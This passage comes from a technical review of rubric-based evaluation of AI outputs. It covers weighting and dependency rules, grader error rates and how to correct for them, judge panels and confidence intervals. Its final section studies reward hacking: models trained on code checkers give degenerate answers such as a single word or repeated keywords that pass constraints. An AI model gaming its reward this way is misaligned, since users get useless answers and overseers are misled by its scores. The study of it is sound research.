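which means that *A* must be above 0.6. The researchers based the cut-off of 0.8 on user feedback about how much failure people tolerate. The benchmark reports this priority score alongside the other two:

| Model | Fraction-passed (averaged) | Priority score | Pass-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.908 | 0.783 | 0.699 |
| GPT-4o | 0.886 | 0.735 | 0.653 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 0.853 | 0.672 | 0.581 |
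| ERNIE 4 Turbo | 0.851 | 0.690 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.609 | 0.297 | 0.211 |

The priority score lies between the other two for every model here, but closer to pass-all. The small number of constraints per instruction can explain this. Instructions average 4.2 constraints, of which 1.8 are primary and about 2.4 secondary. The rule requires a response to meet more than 60% of the secondary constraints, so it can miss one only if there are at least three. With one or two, it must meet them all, just as under pass-all.

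GPT-4 Turbo's responses met every constraint more often than ERNIE 4 Turbo's, but ERNIE had the higher priority score. More of ERNIE's imperfect responses must have failed only secondary constraints. Both differences are about two percentage points, so they are weak evidence that either model is better.

The judge's priority scores agreed well with experts' ratings (kappa = 0.77) on a sample of 100 instructions answered by a small model.

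### Rubric trees

Long tasks often have parts that are worth something separately, along with conditions that apply to the whole. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) tests AI systems on 130 web research tasks, and its rubrics arrange the criteria as a tree. The criteria at the ends of the branches are pass or fail, and each higher point, or node, gets its score from the nodes directly below it, called its children. Every child is either critical or non-critical. The score of a node is

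- 0 if any critical child scores below 1;
- otherwise, the average of its non-critical children;
- 1 if it has only critical children and all of them score 1.

One task requires finding five pieces of furniture within a budget. Every check on the wardrobe is critical, so one wrong detail reduces the wardrobe's score to 0. The five pieces are non-critical, so an answer with four correct pieces scores 0.8. The budget is critical, so an answer that exceeds it scores 0. Staying within the budget earns no credit by itself, so an answer that finds no furniture can't get points for it.

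A node can also be sequential, so a failure at one step cancels the later steps. If the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, there is no point in checking the address if the paper is wrong.

*Mind2Web 2* reports partial completion, which is the average score at the top of the tree, and the success rate, which is the share of tasks with a score of exactly 1.

Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, adapted these trees to 120 PowerPoint tasks and found the treatment of critical items too harsh. In one task, an agent had to add a labelled circle to a slide and update a diagram. It added the circle but put it in the wrong place and left the diagram unchanged. The *Mind2Web 2* rule would give this attempt 0, the same as doing nothing. Their replacement, for nodes with both kinds of children, is

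Score = max{0, *C* − *λ*(1 − *N*)}

where *C* is the average score of the critical children, *N* is the average of the non-critical ones, and *λ* is 0.3. If all the children are of one kind, the score is their plain average. Failing half the critical checks now halves the score, and failing every non-critical check costs at most 0.3. An agent that does nothing still scores 0, even though it passes the check for unwanted changes.

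Claude Opus 4.5 completed 45% of the tasks and scored 0.57 on average, while people completed 80% and scored 0.90. Claude's failed attempts therefore averaged 0.22 and people's averaged 0.50, a difference that the success rates don't show.

Both rules give 1 only when every check passes, so the choice between them affects the credit for incomplete work but not the success rate. The softer rule suits a developer who wants to see whether an agent is improving. It would be a poor choice for the furniture task if the buyer can't exceed the budget.

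To test the rubrics, people prepared attempts at four levels of completion, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with those levels. This supports the rubrics as a whole but is weaker evidence for the softer formula, because the researchers had defined "some progress" as a score above 0. A rule that gives such attempts 0 was bound to do badly on this test.

### Criteria that depend on other criteria

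Sometimes a criterion is worth checking only if the response has met another one. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, include many such instructions in their benchmark, ComplexBench. One asks for a description of a painting, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. If a model takes the wrong branch, the other constraints on that branch no longer matter. For a criterion *q* with prerequisites *p*, the adjusted verdict is

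*v*′(*q*) = *v*(*q*) × Π *v*(*p*)

so one failed prerequisite turns a pass into a fail. The final score is the pooled fraction of adjusted verdicts.

The researchers compared the scores with people's preferences on 500 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. The scores agreed with people on 61.4% of pairs with the adjustment and 57.4% without it, a net gain of 20 pairs. A single score from 1 to 10 agreed on 51.2%, so splitting the request into separate questions appears to help more than the adjustment does.

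The rule can be too strict. ComplexBench treats every question about one step as a prerequisite for the questions about the next. One of its examples asks for the year of the *Mona Lisa*, then the background to its creation, then its impact. If the year were wrong, a correct account of the background would get no credit, even though a reader could still use that account.

*INTERLOCK* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses office tasks in which one decision affects several documents. Booking the right flight, for instance, may leave the schedule and budget out of date. The scoring formula multiplies each verdict by the *adjusted* verdicts of its prerequisites, so a failure carries down the chain. If B depends on A and C depends on B, failing A cancels the credit for both B and C.

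Hao and colleagues then sort the criteria into groups. A group's score is the share of its criteria that count as met, or 0 if any essential criterion fails, and the total is a weighted average of the group scores. A required change that was already in place before the agent began earns no credit. The researchers use this score only for diagnosis. They accept a finished job as a training example only if every mandatory criterion passes.

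### The letter under three rules

None of the five constraints on the letter to Ms Okafor depends on another, so a dependency rule would leave the letter's score at 0.8. Under the other rules, the letting agent must decide how much an unsupported fact matters. The table applies three of these rules to the same verdicts, first treating the constraint on facts as serious and then as minor. The date is a primary or critical constraint in both cases.

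| Rule | Facts treated as serious | Facts treated as minor |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, pass mark 80 | 60, fail (facts worth 40 points) | 90, pass (facts worth 10 points) |
| *CFBench* priority score | 0 (a primary constraint fails) | 1 (three of four secondary constraints met) |
| *PPT-EVAL* formula | 0.50 (one of two critical checks fails) | 0.93 (one of four non-critical checks fails) |

A single label moves the priority score across its whole range. The *PPT-EVAL* score changes less, but even 0.50 might seem too high for a letter that the agent shouldn't send.

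### Are the weights worth having?

Weights can bring a score closer to what users care about, but someone has to choose them. *GAPS* (2025), a medical benchmark that derives its criteria from clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent rationale for ranking one criterion above another. A weight of 9 points looks precise, but another physician might have given the same criterion 6.

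How much such a choice matters depends on where the failures fall. If the weights add up to 1 and there are *n* criteria, then

Weighted score − fraction passed = Σᵢ (*w*ᵢ − 1/*n*)*v*ᵢ

This is zero if the failed criteria have average weight. The weights largely cancel out when there are many criteria and the failures are spread across heavy and light ones, but not when there are five criteria and one failure, as in the letter.

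In the October 2026 experiment by Qian and colleagues, neither a hierarchy nor a more elaborate weighting scheme brought a consistent gain. Their baseline was a plain list of criteria, but it also used weights, based on a model's rating of each criterion's importance from 1 to 5.

The experiment therefore doesn't show whether scoring with weights is better than scoring without them, though it suggests that refining weights is rarely worth much effort. It didn't test required criteria or pass marks, which can change a score far more than new weights can.

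Choosing the required criteria is also easier to justify than choosing exact weights. The letting agent can probably say whether a letter with an invented fact is fit to send, but would struggle to say whether the fact is worth 30 points or 40. If a benchmark uses weights, publishing the verdict on each criterion lets readers who disagree with the weights apply their own without regrading the responses.

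## How grading mistakes change the two scores

A score combines the grader's verdicts, so it includes the grader's mistakes. To describe their effect, let *p* be the true share of constraints that the responses meet, *a* the false-fail rate (the share of met constraints that the grader fails), and *b* the false-pass rate (the share of violated constraints that the grader passes).

### From single verdicts to totals

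A constraint gets a pass if the response meets it and the grader agrees, or if the response violates it and the grader misses the violation. So

Observed fraction-passed = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

A response that meets all *n* of its constraints counts as all-pass only if the grader judges every one correctly. If the grader's errors are independent, this has probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. A response that violates *k* constraints counts as all-pass if the grader misses every violation and judges the other constraints correctly, which has probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*b*ᵏ.

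Suppose each response has ten constraints, the model meets each one independently with *p* = 0.9, and the grader has *a* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.2. Out of 1,000 responses, the grader would sort them like this:

| | Marked all-pass | Marked as failing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all ten constraints | 257 | 92 | 349 |
| Violates at least one | 65 | 586 | 651 |
| Total | 322 | 678 | 1,000 |

Grading mistakes lower the fraction-passed score from 0.900 to 0.893 and the pass-all score from 0.349 to 0.322. The grader is much less accurate on individual responses than these small changes suggest. It rejects 92 of the 349 perfect responses (26%), and 65 of the 322 responses it marks all-pass (about one in five) contain a violation.

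The totals look nearly right because the two kinds of error mostly cancel. Across the 10,000 constraints in the 1,000 responses, the grader makes 270 false fails and 200 false passes, but these 470 wrong verdicts lower the number of passes by only 70. The errors cancel exactly when *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.87 here. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a grader overrates models below this level and underrates models above it. The errors also multiply the gap between any two models' fraction-passed scores by 1 − *a* − *b*, so a true lead of 10 points appears as 7.7.

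Human graders' errors can cancel too. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading students' written answers, raters often disagreed about individual criteria, but some of those differences cancelled out in the summed scores.

The longer the rubric, the more the pass-all verdicts suffer. The rubrics in GDP.xlsx, the spreadsheet benchmark by Garre and colleagues, have between 3 and 30 criteria. With the same error rates as above:

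| Constraints | True pass-all | Observed pass-all | Perfect responses rejected | All-pass responses with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.712 | 9% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 26% | 20% |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 60% | 49% |

Wei and colleagues also found this loss in a real model judge, whose grades matched people's less often on whole tasks than on single checklist items.

Only constraints with unreliable graders add to the chance that a perfect output is rejected under pass-all scoring. If code checks the word count, bullets and date in the letter to Ms Okafor without error, and a judge with *a* = 0.03 checks the other two constraints, 6% of perfect letters are rejected. If that judge checked all five, 14% would be.

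### Why a high correlation proves little

A high correlation with human scores, which evaluators often cite to defend a judge, doesn't rule out frequent grading mistakes. With the error rates above, the judge passes a fifth of all violations, and models that truly meet 50%, 70% and 90% of their constraints would get observed scores of 58.5%, 73.9% and 89.3%. These points lie on a straight line, so the correlation between true and observed scores is exactly 1. The same is true of any grader with *a* + *b* below 1, as long as its error rates are the same for every model.

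Nagl (2026) gives an example using exam marks in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*. If every mark is three points too high, the marks still correlate perfectly with the correct ones and the ranking stays the same, but some candidates pass who should have failed.

Nagl also cites a Polish study in which a model judge gave three model-written court judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, even though it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. The examining committee had failed all three, with 8 to 37 points. Nagl recommends counting wrong passes and wrong fails separately, which would have exposed the problem.

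### When errors cluster

The pass-all score depends on whether the grader's mistakes are spread out or fall in the same responses, but the expected fraction-passed score is the same either way because it is an average. Suppose the judge sometimes misreads a whole response and fails everything in it, but otherwise never fails a met constraint. With *a* = 0.03, it would reject 3% of perfect responses. If it instead never wrongly failed more than one constraint per response, it would reject 30%. The 26% in the worked case is close to the maximum for that error rate.

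The effect of grading mistakes also depends on how a model's failures cluster. In an earlier example, model A met all ten constraints in 60% of its letters and five in the rest, while model B missed exactly one in every letter. With the same grader, model A's pass-all score would fall from 0.60 to 0.44, because the grader rejects many perfect letters and almost never misses five violations at once. Model B's would rise from 0 to 0.15, entirely from letters whose one violation the grader missed. The measured gap between the models would be 29 points instead of the true 60.

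### When errors differ between models

A grader with the same error rates for every model can distort the size of a lead in fraction-passed scores, but it can't reverse it, apart from chance. A grader that is more lenient with one model can. Suppose model C meets 90% of its constraints and model D meets 89%, but model D's violations are harder to spot, so the judge misses 40% of them instead of 20%. With ten independent constraints, the scores would be:

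| | True fraction | Observed fraction | True pass-all | Observed pass-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.349 | 0.322 |
| Model D | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.312 | 0.378 |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal with real models. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the judges' verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

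Rubric grading may have the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, apply 931 criteria to reports from three research systems. The judges disagreed on 600 of the 2,793 verdicts, and in 452 of those Gemini passed what Claude failed. Replacing Claude with Gemini would therefore raise the share of criteria passed by about 11 percentage points. The judges' agreement also varied by system, with a kappa of 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the strongest. These results don't show which judge was wrong, but they make it risky to assume that either judge has the same error rates for all three systems.

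### Measuring the error rates

To estimate *a* and *b*, people have to grade some of the same responses as the judge. The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Draw whole responses at random from each model under comparison.
2. Have people mark every constraint without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Among the constraints that people marked as met, count the share that the judge failed. This estimates *a*.
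4. Among those that people marked as violated, count the share that the judge passed. This estimates *b*.

The fourth step usually has too little data. If the model meets 90% of its constraints, 200 human verdicts contain about 20 violations. If the judge passes four of them, the estimate of *b* is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%. If the judge passes 20 of 100 violations, the interval narrows to about 13% to 29%, but finding 100 violations takes about 1,000 randomly sampled human verdicts.

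People can find violations with less work by sampling equal numbers of the judge's passes and fails, because violations are much more common among the fails. But the raw counts from such a sample are misleading. In the worked case, 100 passes would contain about 2 violations, and 100 fails would contain about 75 violations and 25 constraints that the response met. Counting these directly gives a false-pass rate of 3% and a false-fail rate of 21%, when the true rates are 20% and 3%. The evaluator has to weight each sampled verdict by the number of verdicts it represents, here in a ratio of 893 for the passes to 107 for the fails. Even then, the estimate of *b* depends heavily on the two violations found among the passes.

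Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot sample of about ten responses that people accept and ten that they reject, then choosing the rest to make the corrected score as precise as possible. If their rule were applied to single constraints in the worked case, the sample would have roughly three met constraints for every violated one. Mistakes on met constraints affect the fraction-passed score most because more constraints are met than violated. Someone who mainly wants to know how many bad letters get through needs a larger share of violated constraints in the sample.

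Human grading has to be independent to be a useful standard. Nagl cites research showing that people agree more with an earlier grader when they have seen that grader's score. Nagl also advises testing the judge on different tasks from those used to adjust it, and repeating the test whenever the judge model changes. In one study, updates to a model shifted how severely it graded by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

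### Correcting the score

Once *a* and *b* are known, rearranging the first formula gives the true rate:

Corrected fraction = (observed fraction − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

In the worked case, the correction gives (0.893 − 0.2)/0.77 = 0.9. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction becomes unstable when its denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is small. *J* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. An error of one point in the observed fraction becomes an error of 1.3 points in the corrected fraction when *J* is 0.77, and 10 points when *J* is 0.1.

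On Fiedler's biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for Gemma's answers. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the wrong result worse, moving Gemma from 12.7 points behind to 33.0 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference of −0.2 points, but the confidence interval, from −63.5 to +52.8, was too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and making a weaker claim when *J* is low or differs between models.

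A second method, prediction-powered inference, avoids the division. It takes the judge's pass rate over all responses and subtracts the average amount by which the judge's verdicts exceeded the human ones in the sample. A tuned version uses

Corrected fraction = *H* + *λ*(*G* − *G*ₛ)

where *H* is the human pass rate in the sample, *G* is the judge's pass rate over all the other responses, and *G*ₛ is the judge's pass rate in the sample. With *λ* = 1 this is the plain method. With *λ* = 0 it ignores the judge, and the best value lies in between if the judge is poor.

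In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that even the plain version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Their variance formulas give the following 95% margins for the worked case, with 200 random human verdicts and enough machine verdicts to make their sampling error negligible. These margins assume the verdicts are independent, so real margins would be wider.

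| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, plain | ±3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | ±2.8 points |

The judge's thousands of extra verdicts improve the estimate less than one might expect. With a worse judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction can be less precise than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive a condition showing that this happens at every true score when the judge's two error rates are equal and above about 15%. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to improve on the human labels alone.

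Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives biased results when the share of good responses in the human sample differs from the share in the full set, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't. This would happen if, for example, the sample came from last month's weaker model. Prediction-powered inference also can't make up for a very poor judge. On the biology questions, its tuned version correctly put Gemma ahead, but with one judge it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

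With either method, an evaluator can't get the pass-all score by correcting the fraction-passed score and raising it to the power *n*, because real failures cluster in the same responses. The pass-all score needs its own correction, based on error rates for whole responses. In the worked case, the grader accepts 73.7% of perfect responses and 10.0% of flawed ones, so *J* is 0.64 for whole responses, compared with 0.77 for single constraints. With 30 constraints, the whole-response *J* would be 0.38. The rate at which the grader accepts flawed responses also depends on how many violations they contain. For the same grader, that rate is 15% with model B's letters and practically zero with model A's, so the correction for one model won't suit another even if the grader's error rates are the same for every constraint.

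### Repeated verdicts and panels

Correcting a total doesn't correct the individual verdicts. To correct those, evaluators often ask the same judge again or ask several judges. Asking the same judge again has little effect if its verdicts hardly change. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), where the same judge gave three verdicts, on average only 1.27% of verdicts differed from the majority, so voting could change very few of them.

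A panel of different judges can do more, depending on how it combines their votes. The table continues the worked example with judges whose errors are independent.

| Rule | Perfect responses rejected | All-pass responses with a violation | Observed fraction | Observed pass-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 26% | 20% | 0.893 | 0.322 |
| Majority of three | 3% | 11% | 0.908 | 0.381 |
| Pass only if all three agree | 60% | 1% | 0.822 | 0.141 |
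| Two judges, with a person settling disagreements | 1% | 4% | 0.903 | 0.361 |

The true fraction-passed score is 0.900 and the true pass-all score is 0.349. Taking the majority of three verdicts reduces the wrong verdicts from 470 in 10,000 to 128, but it moves both scores slightly further from their true values because it removes most of the false fails that had been offsetting false passes. A more accurate grader can therefore produce a less accurate score, and an evaluator who chooses the judge whose total is closest to the human total may choose a less accurate judge.

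Real judges share many errors. If the average correlation between the errors of *k* judges is *ρ*, their votes carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 people as the standard. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine votes worth 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong. The panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel. A third of the items were ones on which people themselves disagreed most, so the figures may be worse than for clear constraints.

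Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that better judges can share more of their errors. Three leading models from different developers picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding weaker open models made a panel's votes more independent but didn't necessarily make it more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

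Peng and colleagues found that the leading judges they tested on rubric criteria made mostly different mistakes, so how much judges' mistakes overlap probably depends on the task. An evaluator can measure the overlap on the human-labelled sample before paying for a panel of judges.

### Dropping the criteria that judges dispute

Disagreement may also mean that the criterion is unclear. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use a panel to find such criteria and remove them. For each criterion, they count the responses on which all the judges agree and compute

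(1 + number with full agreement) / (2 + number graded)

At their strictest setting, they keep a criterion only if this value is at least 0.8. With ten responses, full agreement on nine gives 0.83, but full agreement on eight gives 0.75, so they would drop a criterion with full agreement on only eight.

On a set of legal tasks, this raised the panel's kappa with human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743. An older rule keeps a criterion only if all the judges agree on every response, so it discards more criteria as more models are tested. If each judge independently errs on 4.5% of verdicts, three judges would agree on all ten responses for about a quarter of the criteria, and on all 20 responses for about 6%, even if every criterion were clear.

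Even the softer rule dropped more than half the criteria on two sets of financial tasks. Judges that agree with each other can also all be too lenient. On the legal tasks, the judges passed between 55.6% and 62.9% of the criteria, while people passed 47.1%.

Dropping a disputed constraint can also inflate pass-all scores. If the judges disagreed about tone and the evaluator dropped that constraint, a rude letter to Ms Okafor could count as meeting every requirement. Rewording the criterion or having a person grade it would keep tone in the score.

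### Reviewing disputed verdicts

People can't recheck every verdict, so one option is to send them only those on which two judges disagree. In the last row of the table above, the judges disagree on 8.4% of the verdicts. Settling those reduces the number of wrong verdicts from 470 to 48, and in the remaining 48 both judges are wrong. If the judges share many errors, people will have fewer disagreements to review but will miss more mistakes.

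Judges on a weaker panel disagree more often. When Looram and colleagues compared their two panels of five judges, the large models split three to two on 6% to 12% of criteria, and the small models on 29% to 32%. Sending every three-to-two split to a person would cancel much of the savings from using small models.

Reviewers need to check a sample of the passes as well as the fails. Checking only the fails is a common shortcut, since a fail can be unfair to the model, but it can make a pass-all score less accurate. In the worked case, 386 of 1,000 responses would have a single failed constraint, so overturning one verdict would be enough to pass each of them. Checking those verdicts would restore 80 of the 92 perfect responses that the grader had rejected, but it would also pass 18 responses with a violation that the grader had missed on another constraint. The pass-all score would rise from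 0.322 to 0.420, much further from the true 0.349.

For decisions about individual responses, Nagl recommends having people review any result that is close to the pass mark or rests on evidence the program can't find in the response, however confident the judge is. This can be a lot of work. In one calculus exam Nagl cites, people had to grade about 70% of the items for the overall grading to reach human accuracy.

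### Confidence intervals

Even with a perfect grader, a score would vary with the choice of tasks. A hundred letters with ten constraints each yield 1,000 verdicts, but they aren't independent, because failures cluster within responses. If any two verdicts on the same letter have a correlation of 0.2, the formula for panels also applies, and the 1,000 verdicts carry as much information as about 357 independent ones. At a fraction-passed score of 0.9, the 95% margin is ±3.1 points, compared with ±1.9 if the verdicts were independent. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions made standard errors up to three times larger on real benchmarks.

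The bootstrap handles this without a formula:

1. From the 100 graded letters, draw 100 at random, allowing repeats. Each letter brings all ten of its verdicts.
2. Compute the fraction-passed and pass-all scores for this new set.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each score.

If the benchmark uses several attempts per task, each draw should select a whole task with all its attempts. In a comparison of two models on the same tasks, each draw should include both models' responses, so that a hard task counts against both.

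*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Opus 5 alone with a system that combines several models' answers, using 100 research tasks with 3,934 criteria. The combined system scored 0.47 points higher, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.69 to 1.61, so the result doesn't show which is better.

The same paper shows how much an interval can leave out, because its intervals cover the choice of tasks but not differences in which models produced the answers. The system beat a simpler way of combining answers by 1.87 points, with an interval from 0.33 to 3.48. On the 68 tasks where the recorded model versions matched, it lost by 1.69 points, with an interval from −2.80 to −0.62. Both intervals exclude zero, but in opposite directions.

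*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the normal approximation for confidence intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred items. If all of 20 letters pass every constraint, both that approximation and the bootstrap give an interval of zero width. The Wilson method, which suits small samples better, gives 84% to 100%. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the bootstrap also gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups to draw from. If 70 questions are about only five documents, they may be closer to five independent observations than to 70.

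Adding judges doesn't increase the number of responses being graded. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of answers on samples of 100 questions, with ten judges per question. They found a significant difference in 79% of the samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% when they used one result per question.

None of these intervals accounts for the grader's errors. Grading more responses only narrows the interval around the wrong value. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 graded responses, the interval around the raw score almost never contained the true score. To include the correction's uncertainty, the evaluator can redraw the human-labelled responses as well, re-estimate the error rates each time, and use them to correct each new score. On Chatbot Arena, where people had labelled every comparison, Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates from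 a random tenth of the comparisons and tested on the rest. The corrected intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

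## What the scores miss, and what happens when models are trained on them

A response can meet every constraint and still be useless, even if every verdict is correct. If the rubric for the letter to Ms Okafor had only the three code-checkable constraints, a text that repeated "boiler" 160 times, with three bullet marks and one "1 March", would get a pass-all score of 1. No ordinary model would write such a letter, but a model trained to satisfy the checkers might.

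### High scores on IFBench, poor answers

In their October 2026 paper *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues measured constraint satisfaction and answer quality separately on IFBench, which adds code-checkable constraints to real requests. They used the pass-all score with loose checking for constraint satisfaction. Three model judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated answer quality from 1 to 10, based on how well each response answered the request. Among current frontier models, those with higher constraint scores tended to have lower quality scores.

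Every model the researchers also tested without the constraints answered those requests well. Adding the constraints lowered the quality of the answers, most of all for the models with the highest constraint scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with an explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker gave that answer full credit, and the judges rated it 2.00.

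Some loss of quality is unavoidable because a constraint can rule out the best answer. Pyatkin and colleagues cite a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. But an explanation can easily contain five numbers, so requiring them didn't make the loss of quality in DeepSeek's reply unavoidable.

### How verdicts become a reward

Many of the training experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A training step works roughly like this:

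1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. Graders mark the constraints, and a formula turns each response's verdicts into its reward.
3. A program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. Training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Usually a penalty also keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting version.

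Suppose the reward is the fraction of the three code-checkable constraints that the letter meets. A careful letter of 205 words gets a reward of 2/3, and the repeated "boiler" gets 1, so if both are in the same group, training favours the repeated word over the careful letter. Raising the reward in ways that don't serve its purpose is called reward hacking, or gaming the reward.

### Training on code checkers alone

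Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 95,373 prompts, each with one to five code-checkable constraints. The reward was the fraction of constraints passed. They also trained each configuration with their own corrected reward, CALIF. The table shows the average results on IFBench.

| | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
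| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Trained on checkers alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Trained with CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

In one test prompt, a user pasted in a Python function, asked what it did, and said no word should appear more than five times in the answer. The untrained model's explanation met this constraint and got 7 out of 10 for quality. After training on checkers alone, the model replied with one word, "config", which also met the constraint but got 1 out of 10 for quality.

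Many constraints are easier to meet with less text. On constraints about individual words, training produced the largest gains in constraint satisfaction, the largest drop in quality and much shorter responses. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points where training turned a failed check into a pass, and by 1.26 points where the model passed both before and after training. The constraint can't explain the second drop, because the better answers from before training had already met it.

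A minimum length can have the opposite effect. Pyatkin and colleagues asked a trained model what price would maximize a flower shop's profit. The answer had to be at least 972 words long and include "interview" at least five times, along with several other keywords. The model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold instead of calculating the price.

Training on code checkers also lowered scores on requests without added constraints. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model this way, its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points.

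They then added a reward model, trained on preferences between answers, to score how well each response answered the prompt. If a response passed at least one check, they added 1 point when the reward model scored it above 7 and subtracted 0.5 when it didn't. The AlpacaEval score rose to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30. This recovered most of the lost quality but gave up about three-quarters of the gain in constraint satisfaction.

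Model judges scored answer quality in these experiments. For the trained models, Yoon and colleagues used only GPT-5.6 Sol, with a prompt that asks about depth and creativity, which may favour longer answers. They also tested the models on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, where the criteria include meaning and usefulness. The models trained on checkers alone beat their starting versions on only 14 of 45 measures, while those trained with CALIF did so on 40. These benchmarks also rely on model judges, but the judges mark specific criteria, so a bias towards long answers is less likely to explain the results. Some bad answers, such as "config" given as an explanation, are also obvious without a judge.

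### CALIF's likelihood range

CALIF stands for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following. For a request *x*, constraints *c* and response *y*, Bayes' rule gives

p(*y* | *x*, *c*) ∝ p(*c* | *x*, *y*) × p(*y* | *x*)

The first factor on the right is the chance that the response meets the constraints, which the checkers estimate. The second is how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone, and a reward based only on checkers leaves it out. CALIF estimates it with a frozen copy of the starting model, as the average log-probability of each token:

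*ℓ*(*y*) = (1/|*y*|) Σₜ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens)

A reply of "config" to a request for an explanation is improbable, so its *ℓ* is low.

Before training, the starting model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The program computes *ℓ* for both, leaving the constraints out of the prompt each time. The first value, *ℓ*₀, is the lower end of the range and the second, *ℓ*₁, is the upper end. If *v* is the fraction of constraints passed, the reward is

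- *v*, if *ℓ*(*y*) is below *ℓ*₀;
- *v* + 0.1, if *ℓ*(*y*) is between *ℓ*₀ and *ℓ*₁ and *v* is above 0;
- 0, if *ℓ*(*y*) is above *ℓ*₁.

If *ℓ*₀ happens to be higher than *ℓ*₁, there is no bonus, and the reward is *v* up to *ℓ*₁ and 0 above it.

CALIF has an upper limit because repetitive text is highly predictable. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly, the responses of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. With CALIF, quality was 4.01 with both limits, 3.51 without the upper limit, and 2.16 without the lower limit.

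The bonus is too small to make up for a missed constraint. There are at most five constraints, so meeting each one adds at least 0.2 to the score. With five constraints, a full answer that meets all five earns 1.1, a one-word reply that meets all five earns 1.0, and a full answer that misses one earns 0.9. The bonus mostly matters when comparing responses that meet the same number of constraints.

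CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 7.7 points, compared with 18.0 for checkers alone. The real loss is smaller than that difference, because the 18.0-point gain includes replies like "config". A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model did worse than CALIF. When the penalty was strong enough to restore Qwen3-1.7B's quality to 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2 to 23.0, whereas CALIF raised it to 28.8.

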